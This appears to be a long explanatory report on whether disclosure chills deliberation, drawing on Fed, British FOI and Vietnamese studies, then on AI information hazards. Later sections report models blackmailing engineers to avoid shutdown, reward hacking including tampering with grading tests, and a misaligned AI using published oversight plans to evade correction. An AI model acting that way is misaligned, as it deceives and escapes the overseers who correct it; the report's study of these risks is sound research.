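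Hansen and his co-authors tried to find out whether colleagues learned more or less from newcomers, who prepared more but dissented less. To measure influence, they used a computer to sort the committee's vocabulary into 40 subjects by which words tended to occur together. They then took the subjects that best predicted policy disagreement and compared those each member raised in the first round with those every member raised in the second. A member scores highly if colleagues take up her subjects, and more highly still if those colleagues are influential. PageRank, a method of ranking web pages, uses the same idea. Another version of the score compares the policy round at one meeting with the policy round at the next.

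After 1993, newcomers' influence rose relative to that of members with 20 more years' experience. The rise was 1.8% to 6.7% within a meeting and 0.8% to 5.5% from one meeting to the next, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

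However, a newcomer can score as influential without influencing anyone. Suppose she cautiously confines herself to the subjects that Greenspan always talks about. When he talks about them again at the next meeting, she will score as influential, though she was following him. This problem is greatest for the score that runs from one policy round to the next, which also produced the largest estimate for Greenspan. The first-round score is more convincing because newcomers had become less like their colleagues in that round. Influence also doesn't imply accuracy, and Hansen and his co-authors say that their finding does not show that monetary policy improved.

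### Why less dissent can mean better decisions

Suppose two members each have independent evidence that points to the right policy 80% of the time, and that higher and lower rates are right equally often. If one member always recommends higher rates and the other always recommends lower ones, they disagree at every meeting and each is right half the time. If an audience then shames them both into following their evidence, dissent falls because their advice improves. Each is now right 80% of the time, and they disagree at only 32% of meetings (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

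In a second example, three members already follow their own evidence and decide by majority, and they are right 90% of the time. If two of them start copying the third, dissent disappears and the committee is right only 80% of the time. A researcher who counted dissents would see fewer of them in both examples and couldn't tell which had happened.

Committee members can dissent less often and still disagree. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes lasting differences in what members believe about the economy, such as how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. It attributes the committee's united front to the chair's power over the decision.

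### Was the advice right more often?

Judging whether publication helped requires a way to tell good advice from bad. Iaryczower and colleagues built a statistical model to do this, using 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They classed each recommendation as "hawkish" (for the higher interest rate) or "dovish" (for the lower one). They assumed that the economy is always either in a boom, when the hawkish recommendation is correct, or in a recession, when the dovish one is.

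In the model, each member has some private evidence about the state, a leaning towards one kind of mistake over the other, and a concern for reputation. A member recommends the higher rate if:

Pr(boom | evidence) ≥ π + Δ × R

π is the member's leaning, which is below one-half for a hawk and above it for a dove. Δ is how much the member cares about reputation, and R is how much better a dovish recommendation would look to outsiders than a hawkish one. Take a hawk with a π of 0.4, who would ordinarily recommend the higher rate whenever she thought a boom was at least 40% likely. Because outsiders know her leaning, they learn little about her ability from another hawkish recommendation, whereas a dovish one makes her look knowledgeable. If that reputational benefit adds 0.1 to her threshold, the threshold rises to 50%, the same as for a member with no leaning.

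In the model, when deliberations are secret, outsiders see only the committee's decision, so a member's recommendation affects her reputation only when it would tip the majority. When deliberations are public, outsiders see every recommendation, so reputation matters much more.

The first step of the estimation uses the staff's economic forecasts and the pattern of recommendations to estimate how likely a boom was at each meeting, and how often each member recommended the higher rate with and without a boom. If the forecasts pointed to a boom and nearly everyone, including the doves, wanted higher rates, the method treats a boom as very likely. The second step estimates the leanings, quality of evidence and concern for reputation that would explain those recommendations. A member might favour low rates out of conviction or out of concern for reputation. The events of 1993 help to separate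 the two, because a member's convictions shouldn't depend on the audience.

Iaryczower and colleagues then used the model to simulate every meeting under both rules. Transparency generally produced more correct recommendations in recessions, and secrecy produced more in booms. When the results were weighted by how likely a recession or a boom was at the time, transparency did better throughout the 38 years. The paper plots this advantage for each meeting but gives no average, so its overall size is hard to state.

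The gain came from members hiding their leanings. Hawks became more dovish and doves more hawkish, because each wanted to look like an unbiased expert. Members also contradicted what outsiders expected more often, as Levy's theory predicts for experts trying to stand out, but this effect was smaller. Conformity with the chair for the sake of reputation was close to zero under secrecy, but once the debates became public it rose among governors and fell among regional presidents.

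These are the only estimates here of whether the advice was right, and they contradict the view that less dissent must have meant worse policy. But several assumptions carry the result:

- **What counts as correct.** Nobody observed the true state of the economy in the model's sense. The researchers inferred it partly from the recommendations, on the assumption that members err independently once the state is known. If members all copied Greenspan or trusted the same bad forecast, their agreement could pass for knowledge.
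- **What members know.** Each member's evidence is equally good under both rules, and members don't pass it to each other. Publication therefore can't make them prepare harder, which would favour transparency. Nor can it make them conceal their doubts, which is what Greenspan feared and what the students did in Zurich.
- **Whom members imitate.** The model includes experts who always know the state and say so, and estimates that a member has about a one-in-two chance of being one. Members improve by imitating these people. If outsiders admired someone less reliable, imitation could make the advice worse.
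- **Which mistakes matter.** The overall result treats errors in booms and recessions as equally bad. Somebody who worried mainly about inflation could prefer secrecy.

A less important simplification is that outsiders in the model see only the decision, although the Fed already published formal votes by name before 1993. When Iaryczower and his co-authors added formal votes and a penalty for dissenting in them, the model fit those votes well, and they concluded that leaving the votes out had not introduced a significant bias.

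An audience can also strengthen a bias, as the regional presidents show. Their recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts under transparency, but not under secrecy. As a district's unemployment moved from 3 points below the national rate to 3.35 points above it, the estimated chance that its president disagreed with the chair fell from 29% to zero. Presidents usually wanted higher rates than the chair did, but high local unemployment made them more willing to accept the chair's lower rate. In simulations, larger regional differences led to more mistakes under transparency and had no effect under secrecy. The presidents seem to have been performing partly for people in their districts, who cared more about the local economy than the national one.

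### From interest rates to the water plant

The Fed's committee resembles the meeting about the water-plant test in some important ways. Its members are specialists with known leanings and reputations to protect, and Hansen and colleagues describe it under Greenspan as working like an advisory committee with a single decision-maker. This makes it a closer match for six people advising a chief executive than the Zurich experiment, which used pairs of students and required unanimity. In front of a knowledgeable audience, the head of product might gain credibility by admitting that the test was worrying, and the head of safety by admitting that the filter worked. But if one cared mostly about investors' opinions and the other about campaigners', they would be in the same position as the regional presidents, and an audience could push them further apart.

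The finding that transparency improved the advice is harder to apply to AI companies. The Fed's committee meets about eight times a year to answer nearly the same question, so outsiders have a long record from which to learn how each member leans. A company may make only a few major release decisions a year, each about a different system. Critics can also compare the Fed's advice with inflation and unemployment figures, while an AI company that withholds a model may never find out whether it was right.

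Fed members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. Employees of an AI company who expected publication within months would have more immediate worries, such as a lawsuit or their next job, and might change their behaviour more. We can't tell from the Fed's experience how much more, or what happens when an adversary is reading.

People who judge new AI systems have short track records, so the Fed's newcomers are probably a better guide to how they would behave in public than its veterans are. With an audience, they might bring better figures but ask fewer questions. At the water-plant meeting, asking who had measured the filter may have been the most useful contribution.

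## Does the threat of disclosure silence debate or move it elsewhere?

After members of the Federal Reserve's committee learned that outsiders would read their transcripts, newcomers asked fewer questions in the policy round. A reader of the transcripts can't tell whether they dropped those questions or asked them privately beforehand. The decision suffers if people keep their doubts to themselves. If they raise them off the record, the decision may be as good as before, but outsiders and successors can't learn from the argument.

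A chilling effect is a loss of frankness in speech or records caused by the prospect of disclosure. Robert Hazell, a constitutional scholar at University College London, described three forms of it to a government-appointed review in October 2015: less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers and a poorer written record (Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL*). Any of these could happen at the AI company with the worrying water-plant test. The engineer could leave an awkward figure out of her briefing, the head of safety could keep her doubts to herself, or all six people could speak freely but record only the decision to release the model.

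### What British officials and ministers reported

Britain's Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2005, lets anyone ask a public body for recorded information. Departments may withhold internal policy discussions unless the public interest favours releasing them. So an official who writes a candid memo can't be certain it will stay private.

*The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) was the first systematic evaluation of the law. The researchers interviewed about 100 people in central government and found little sign of a general chilling effect. Ministers firmly believed there was one, but officials took a more balanced view and pointed out that any particular piece of advice was unlikely to be requested. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012), the researchers concluded that the quality of advice had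 not suffered, but that the written record was sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself.

Figures from the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016), known as the Burns Commission, suggest that the officials had judged the odds correctly. Central government received more than 400,000 requests between 2005 and 2015. Departments used the exemption for policy discussion about 8,000 times, and 213 of those refusals reached the information commissioner, who enforces the Act. The commissioner ruled wholly or partly against the department in 90 of them. But Hazell said that some officials he interviewed had one case at the front of their minds, an order to release Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war.

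In 2012, Jack Straw, a former home secretary, told Parliament's Justice Committee that he knew of departments that held meetings without minutes for fear of disclosure. Another witness said that ministers found a medium the Freedom of Information Act didn't cover, and that their mobile phone bills went up. The committee still found very limited evidence of a chilling effect and rejected wholesale changes to the Act, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*.

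Straw later sat on the Burns Commission, which concluded that the Act was "generally working well" and needed no radical change, although many people had expected it to restrict the Act. The commission still accepted the reasoning behind the chilling effect. It argued that low odds of disclosure don't reassure officials, because they can't know in advance which memo somebody will request. It recommended that the law should protect frank deliberation even after a decision, since a minister who had rejected official advice would face criticism as soon as the advice came out. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the commission did not show that anybody had changed what they wrote.

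The commission also considered risk registers, which public bodies use to list and rate what could go wrong with a project. These are the closest British equivalent to the water-plant test. Kent County Council warned that staff who expected publication might leave risks off the list, and that managers would then face "nasty surprises". The commission decided that risk assessments needed no extra protection.

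### Deleted messages

Worthy and Hazell went further in *Disruptive or beneficial?* (2016) and called the chilling effect a myth. They had looked for it in studies of central government, local government and Parliament. They agreed that records had got worse, but blamed email and mobile phones. Evidence that emerged later makes "myth" too strong a word, at least for politicians.

An inquiry into a failed renewable-heating subsidy in Northern Ireland found that people had kept no records of meetings in order to frustrate information requests. During the Covid pandemic, Vaughan Gething, later first minister of Wales, told a chat group that he was deleting its messages because "They can be captured in an FoI". After somebody mentioned freedom of information in a Scottish chat, the national clinical director described deleting messages as a "pre-bed ritual". Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom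 of Information Act turns 20*, collected these cases and concluded that there was some chilling effect among senior politicians but still no sign of one among officials. If anything, officials had become more careful about keeping records, because they expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one.

The deletions damaged the record, but they don't show that the debate was timid. Gething's group had its conversation before he deleted it, and people who trust that a chat will vanish may be franker in it than in a minuted meeting. Private messages also don't always show an intention to hide. In a 2022 report, the information commissioner found extensive use of private channels at the Department of Health and Social Care, but did not find that people used them to avoid the Act.

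### Why the effect is hard to measure

A chilling effect is hard to detect because the evidence would be memos that nobody wrote. The Act also took effect in 2005, while email was replacing the formal memo, so earlier records make a poor baseline. Worthy gave the Burns Commission other explanations for thinner records, including the fear of leaks and the growing role of ministers' political advisers. As far as he could tell, people were not systematically avoiding written records, according to the commission's *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Dr Ben Worthy*.

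Official statistics are little help here. Worthy points out that departments' use of the exemptions for policy discussion shows no sudden jump. But departments can only withhold documents that exist, so if officials had stopped writing candid memos, the figures could have stayed flat or even fallen.

Interviews have a different weakness, because nearly everyone involved has an interest in the answer. Tony Blair, David Cameron and Liz Truss have all complained that the Act makes governing harder. As prime ministers they had more to fear from disclosure than most, and a chilling effect is a more respectable reason for secrecy than embarrassment. Officials have a motive to deny the effect, since leaving things out of the record is bad practice and destroying information after somebody has requested it is a criminal offence. The ministers' complaints may still be true, as they know better than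 anyone what they have stopped writing down. Belief in a chilling effect can also create one, since a minister who expects his notes to appear in a newspaper will take fewer notes, however low the real risk is.

The Burns Commission received more than 30,000 responses to its call for evidence, but none came from a central government department, even though departments were best placed to document a chilling effect.

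### The meeting before the meeting

*Is Transparency to no avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2007) models how a committee would behave if outsiders insisted on watching it but its members could still talk privately first. The paper calls this unrecorded discussion before the recorded one a pre-meeting. As in Swank and Visser's earlier committee model, members don't know how able they are. Outsiders never learn whether the decision was correct, so they can judge members only by whether they agree with one another.

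Openness works perfectly if nobody talks beforehand. Each member does best to give his honest view, because it is the one most likely to match everyone else's. Once all have spoken, their reputations are fixed, and they have no reason to vote for anything except the better option.

Public disagreement is unpleasant for committee members because it can make them look less able. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) model a committee of three in which each member has a chance π of being able. Outsiders who see all three agree raise that chance to π(1+π)²/(1+3π²) for each member. If one member dissents, they lower his chance to π(1−π)/(1+π) and leave the other two at π. With π at one-half, unanimity raises each member's chance to 64%, while a lone dissenter's drops to 17%.

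So the members pool their views over lunch beforehand, choose an option and agree to support it in the meeting. Outsiders who suspect this will give them less credit for their unity, but a public split would still look worse. As in a closed committee, members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes back a bold change that the evidence doesn't quite support.

The recorded meeting limits how bad this deal can be, because the members still have to carry it out in public. The member most likely to break the deal is the one who cares least about his reputation, and he will do so only if he can change the result. He can vote no if the decision must be unanimous, but under majority rule he has to object aloud and hope that enough colleagues follow, which is more likely when the deal is worse. Swank and Visser therefore see some value even in a scripted public meeting. But a lunch,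 unlike a formal closed meeting, has no voting rule, so seniority or a forceful manner may decide the outcome.

The harm is greater when some members can't join the private talks before the meeting. Swank and colleagues had the Federal Reserve in mind, where the governors work together in Washington and the regional bank presidents are spread across the country. Suppose a change in interest rates is right if at least two of three members have evidence for it. Two governors find in private that they disagree, so the evidence held by the third member, a regional bank president, should decide. If the governors care enough about looking competent, they will hide their split by both arguing for no change, and the president's evidence will have no effect. A closed meeting with all three present would have done better.

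This theory offers another explanation for the fall in recorded dissent at the Federal Reserve after 1993, which was much larger among governors than among presidents. The governors may have disagreed as often as before, but voiced their disagreements before the meetings. Greenspan had warned that publication would lead to one-on-one discussions beforehand, with meetings "merely announcing already agreed-upon positions" (quoted by Swank and Visser). Swank and colleagues judged their model to be broadly consistent with the record of dissent that Meade and Stasavage had used.

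Nobody took minutes at those lunches, so the theory is hard to test. Governors who saw the chair every day might also have become more deferential to him without any private deal. Pre-meetings are probably part of the explanation, but they don't explain why newcomers began to quote so many more figures than veterans did. If pre-meetings were common, they weaken the estimate that publication improved the committee's advice, because that estimate assumes members who agreed had reached their views independently.

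### An experiment in Vietnam

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Malesky, Schuler and Tran describe an experiment on 463 delegates to the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state. They chose 144 delegates at random, and the country's leading online newspaper gave each of them a public profile page early in 2010. When the Assembly met that spring, the newspaper added these delegates' speeches and a scorecard, updated daily, that counted their questions and criticisms and compared them with other delegates. It also sent the chosen delegates letters saying that a large audience was following their pages.

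The delegates' remarks were already public before the experiment. Television showed highlights, and the Assembly posted transcripts in files of 200 pages or more. The experiment made it easy to find what a particular delegate had said.

Delegates speak in debates on bills, where they comment on the drafting and rarely offend anybody, and in query sessions, where they question ministers directly and can embarrass powerful people. Most delegates stay silent in query sessions. On average, the profile pages had no detectable effect on the number of questions delegates asked or the share that were critical.

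Malesky and colleagues then compared provinces by the number of internet subscriptions per 100 residents, reasoning that a page matters more where more people can read it. The table shows what their most detailed estimates imply for a delegate with a page, compared with a similar delegate without one. The first two effects are changes since the previous session.

| Internet subscriptions per 100 residents | Questions to ministers | Share of questions that were critical | Speeches on bills |
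|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +1.9 points | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 points | 0.0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −4.7 points | +0.3 |
| 8 | −1.2 | −12.1 points | +0.6 |

In the places with the most internet access, delegates with online pages asked fewer questions, criticised less and gave more speeches on safe subjects. Much of this change would not show up in a count of how often they spoke.

Anderson (2013), in the World Bank paper *Sunshine works*, argued that the same results predict a net benefit from transparency. He disputed how Malesky and colleagues had read their combined estimates and their internet variable, and pointed to differences between the two groups of delegates before the experiment began. He found that the predicted effect was positive, though not statistically significant, for the conditions in which more than 80% of delegates worked. The table shows how this is possible, since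 the average province had about 1.3 internet subscriptions per 100 residents, just below the point where the estimated effect changes sign, while a figure of 8 applies only to Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. Anderson also noted that critical speech was more common where more people had internet access.

He is right that the experiment doesn't show transparency silencing the typical delegate. But his "net positive" is no better supported, because it rests on effects too small to distinguish from zero. The fall in criticism in the big cities is suggestive, but internet access was not randomly assigned, and delegates from the two largest cities differ from the rest in many ways. The estimate also depends on the baseline. When Malesky and colleagues compared the session with the average of the previous five, the drop in questions for each extra subscription was about a third as large.

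The result for the next election depends less on the internet variable. Delegates with pages were about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats, mainly because the authorities renominated fewer of them. Chance alone would produce a gap in renominations as large as the one observed a little less than one time in ten. Delegates with pages had won smaller vote shares in 2007, but Malesky and colleagues say that adjusting for such differences between the groups did not change their conclusions.

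Voters don't seem to have been responsible, since turnout and spoiled ballots were much the same whether or not a district's delegate had a page. The authorities, who decide where candidates run, tended to give delegates with pages harder contests if they had questioned ministers, and delegates without pages slightly easier ones if they had. Malesky and colleagues call this evidence tentative because delegates chose whether to speak up. The evidence fits their theory that the party welcomes criticism as information when few people hear it, but punishes it when the public can easily find it.

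### Who can punish the speaker

The effect of an audience seems to depend on who can punish the speaker, and for what. Malesky and colleagues contrast their results with a pilot study in Uganda, which holds competitive elections, where legislators who received public scorecards became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. Ugandan legislators had to worry that voters would punish them for staying silent, while Vietnamese delegates had to worry that the party would punish them for speaking up.

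This reasoning would also explain why British ministers and officials behaved differently under the same law. Ministers can lose office over an embarrassing message, so they have a reason to delete it. Officials kept records because they expected to get into trouble if one was missing.

Staff messages at an AI company may have several readers with different powers. If the engineer at the water-plant meeting knows that her manager can read her messages, she is in much the same position as a delegate from Hanoi, because the manager influences her pay and her next job. She will probably raise fewer awkward questions in writing and say more about safe subjects, such as the layout of the test report. The company would then miss a warning, because she may not feel safe raising the matter aloud either.

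If an employee's objection leaked, the public couldn't punish her directly, but the leak could change how her employer treats her, as the profile pages seem to have changed how the party treated its critics. A chief executive who had welcomed her objection in a meeting might resent seeing it in a newspaper. She would then have reason to speak freely to him but avoid leaving a record that a colleague could forward.

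A subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents, threatens the company and its executives more than it threatens the engineer, so the pressure to keep things off paper should come from the top, as it did among British politicians. The six might argue as frankly as ever by telephone and leave a thin record. They might also settle the question before the minuted meeting. If the engineer works in another city and misses that earlier conversation, she will arrive to find the other five already agreed, as the regional president does in Swank and colleagues' example.

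These predictions are based on civil servants and legislators, and AI staff differ from both. An engineer with scarce skills can find another job, so she has less reason to fear displeasing her employer. Her company's chat system may keep everything by default, so she would have to avoid a record deliberately, such as by deleting a message or picking up the phone. If staff adopted the British officials' habits, this would probably go unnoticed at a company where nobody checked for missing records. An investigator who later found no written objection to the release could not conclude that nobody had objected.

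## Can published plans help an adversary?

The evidence so far concerns how an audience affects the speakers. Some readers could also misuse what they learn. For example, if the record of the water-plant meeting showed which requests the filter misses, an attacker could make those requests.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguished several forms of information hazard, the risk of harm from spreading true information. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or only an idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, if competent people can work out the rest. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be hazardous. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the effective ones, so people who discuss their own greatest weaknesses do part of that search for him.

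This attention hazard matters most for deliberation, because people debating strategy sort risks by importance. An attacker who read a list of two hundred possible weaknesses wouldn't know where to start unless he also read that six experts had spent most of a meeting on one of them.

Bostrom catalogued the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits. He also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. So showing that a disclosure is hazardous isn't enough to justify secrecy.

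### A test of marginal gain

A simple test is to compare how much the adversary gains from a disclosure, beyond what it would learn anyway, with how much defenders gain. Defenders are the people who can prevent the harm, such as the engineers who could repair the filter.

The risk from a weakness like the one in the filter is roughly a × u, where a is the chance that an attacker finds it and u is the chance that it is still unfixed when that happens. Publication raises a and, if it helps defenders, lowers u. It makes people safer only if u falls by a larger factor than a rises. The table uses invented figures for three cases.

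| Case | Attacker finds the weakness | Weakness still open | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fix available | 20% → 90% | 70% → 5% | 14% → 4.5% |
| No good fix | 20% → 90% | 70% → 60% | 14% → 54% |
| No good fix, but attackers probably know already | 80% → 90% | 70% → 60% | 56% → 54% |

Publication helps in the first case, does great harm in the second and hardly matters in the third.

### People who would misuse AI

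*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out most of the factors in this comparison. The paper was a response to a dispute over GPT-2, an early text-generating model. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released them in stages. Critics, borrowing arguments from computer security, said that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

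Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that these arguments depend on flaws being easy to fix. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems all over the world. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are also hard to change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

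They also argued that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, because the weakest can't use what they read and the strongest would have discovered it anyway. The fact that a hostile state already knows something therefore doesn't justify publishing it. They didn't accept the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, either, and thought researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

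The most prominent case of 2026 concerned software flaws, which are comparatively easy to fix. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) a programme that gave selected organizations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, without a general release. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) puts their number at roughly 50, including Microsoft and Apple. The model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

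Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, expected similar capabilities to spread to attackers before long and saw the restriction as giving the software industry time to prepare. Its value therefore depended on how much defenders repaired in that time. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that it had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity, though flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. In August, Anthropic extended access to the successor model to more security teams (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and in October it set up three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals.

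Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. It had never before published a model card without selling the model (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). The card doesn't record the debate among the people who made the decision, but the case shows that a company can withhold a dangerous model and still give detailed reasons for doing so.

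### Rival companies and states

Rival developers are unusual adversaries because the leading ones can discover most things for themselves. A competitor three weeks from its own release would gain little from reading how the six people tested their model, though a company a year behind would gain more. A planned release date is useful to any competitor until that date passes.

Publishing a plan may hurt the company without hurting the public. If a competitor copied the water-plant test, the company would lose an advantage, but everybody else would probably be safer. Secrecy may also make companies hurry. The head of product wanted to release the model because a competitor was about to release something similar. If the competitor's staff were having the same argument about the same weakness, each company could be rushing because of the other without knowing it.

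States have more to fear from one another. Bostrom notes that a threat can work because nobody is sure how a government would react in a crisis, and that the superpowers may have kept their intentions vague for this reason during the Cold War. Suppose a government has threatened sanctions against any country that builds a certain kind of AI system. If it published a debate in which most ministers thought the sanctions too expensive to impose, the threat would lose much of its force, and corrections from outside experts could not make up for that loss.

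### Political opponents of a safety measure

Suppose the company asks a legislature to require outside testing of AI models. Privately, the security engineer thinks the tests are unreliable, and the chief executive would settle for a voluntary scheme. Knowing both things would help a lobbyist who opposes the bill.

The chief executive's fallback position is sensitive until the negotiations end, because opponents who knew it would have no reason to offer more. The engineer's doubt is different because legislators need to hear it as much as the lobbyist does, and if the tests are unreliable, perhaps the bill should fail. Bostrom doesn't count it as a risk when information enables someone to do harm rightly, as when the police learn where a criminal is. A sound objection to a safety measure is hazardous only if the measure deserves to pass anyway. The legislature is there to decide that, so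 the measure's supporters in particular shouldn't settle it by withholding the objection.

### AI systems that read the plans

In late 2022, a member of the AI safety community argued that researchers should stop posting sensitive safety plans online because a future AI system would read them. Developers train models on as much text as they can collect, possibly including documents their writers thought were private. Nobody knew how to ensure that a very capable system would be aligned, meaning it would pursue the goals its developers intended. A misaligned system that knew how people meant to detect or correct its behaviour could prepare for that. People might then keep relying on a plan that no longer worked, which would be worse than knowing it had failed.

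The argument draws on game theory. A chess player who has found the best move loses nothing if her opponent knows it, but a rock-paper-scissors player will lose if her opponent knows her choice. If overseeing an AI system is more like rock-paper-scissors, some good plans work only while they are secret. The proposal, modeled on the secret Manhattan Project, was to keep using the internet for recruitment and advocacy but move sensitive research off it.

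Other researchers accepted that a system could read the plans but doubted that this would matter much. Secrecy helps only against a misaligned system that would be dangerous with the plans but not without them. Critics thought very few systems would be in that position, which is a version of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. The proposal's author replied that this depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, systems could spend a long time in the zone, and secrecy could allow several more attempts at getting alignment right.

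The critics' other objection was that secrecy would slow the work that is supposed to make AI systems safe. Many AI safety researchers, including the proposal's author, became interested in the problem through public forums. They also use these forums to coordinate and test ideas. As a less disruptive alternative, one critic suggested keeping only the details of particular safety checks out of the training data.

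That narrower proposal holds up better than the original when judged by how much extra help publication gives an adversary. A capable system could work out on its own that people will examine it and might switch it off. It would find the details of a particular safeguard much harder to guess, and outsiders seldom need those details to judge a strategy. The worry has also grown in one respect since 2022, because many AI systems can now search the web as they work and read plans published after their training ended.

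### Text that makes models misbehave

Published text might do harm even if no AI system uses it against anyone. A model trained on a lot of text about AI systems behaving badly may come to behave that way.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by violating the intent of the request, for example by praising a product and leaving out its faults. The researchers used a model to write two large collections of documents. One described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never did this. Neither collection contained examples of the behaviour. They then trained several models further, each on one of the collections, and gave them tasks where reward hacking could earn a high score.

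In the XL model, one of the two most capable, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first collection and fell to 3.5% after the second. In the other, a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first and fell to 2.9% after the second. One of the remaining models showed no rise, and the researchers don't know why. When they added training closer to what a commercial model receives, the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that graded its code, almost disappeared, though smaller effects sometimes remained. In a further experiment, models that had seemed almost cured again sought reward more than others did when the researchers put them in a setting that encouraged it.

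The first collection contained 150 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), about the length of 1,100 novels. Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat the work as preliminary and named the large volume of text as a key limitation.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test by training small models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most writing about AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents, roughly 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems chose badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they chose well. The researchers then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in more than 4,000 scenarios, only some of which the invented documents covered.

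| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The case for keeping safety debates secret is weak, even though writing about AI clearly affected these models. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices by six points in the scenarios they covered and not at all elsewhere. After identical further training, the model trained on them made better choices than the one trained on ordinary text. It would take about 200,000 meeting transcripts of 20,000 words (about 27,000 tokens) each to match the volume of text in this experiment. The filter removed general discussion of AI and science fiction along with the warnings, so we can't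 tell from its success how much the warnings contributed. The models were far less capable than the leading ones, and a choice between two options is a crude measure of how a system would act.

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so they fell back on expectations about AI from their original training text, most likely from science fiction. When the researchers gave a model documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI systems, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. As in Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples greatly reduced the bad behavior without requiring anyone to stop publishing bad examples.

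Text from a single project can still affect a model if it is plentiful and distinctive. Anthropic reported that about 150,000 transcripts from one of its own published experiments had entered the training data of Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes repeated details from the experiment's fictional setting, including an invented chicken company. Further training removed most of this, and Anthropic thought a wider effect on behaviour very unlikely. But Anthropic could no longer rely on tests based on that experiment, because the model had been trained on the material.

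### Filtering instead of secrecy

Developers could leave sensitive text out of training while people still discuss it in public. After the Opus 4 episode, Anthropic began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can find those transcripts and exclude them from training.

Filtering training data works well for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The resulting models lacked the knowledge and were resistant to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach it, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. A model trained on data without safety plans could likewise still use a plan it was given.

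Filtering for behaviour is harder, since almost any text might influence how a model behaves. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts which training examples will cause misalignment and removes them. On a multiple-choice test, it did as well as or better than the alternatives for all four models. On a broader test of one model, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

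*Position* (2026) warns that a filter for dangerous text can just as easily remove unwelcome opinions, and cites reports that Chinese companies already filter out "problematic" information. Filtering also depends on each developer's cooperation and does nothing about human adversaries. For narrow technical material, filtering is still a better first resort than secrecy, because outside experts can keep reading and correcting the material.

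### What needs to stay private

Few parts of a strategy debate would help an adversary much, and most of those lose their value after a time.

| Content | Who could exploit it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or methods that defeat a safeguard | People who would misuse AI | Until somebody fixes the weakness, if anybody can |
| A ranking of unrepaired weaknesses | People who would misuse AI, hostile states | Until the repairs are done |
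| Exact test questions and details of particular safeguards | AI systems | As long as developers rely on them |
| Fallback positions and doubts about carrying out a threat | Political opponents, rival states | Until the negotiation or dispute ends |
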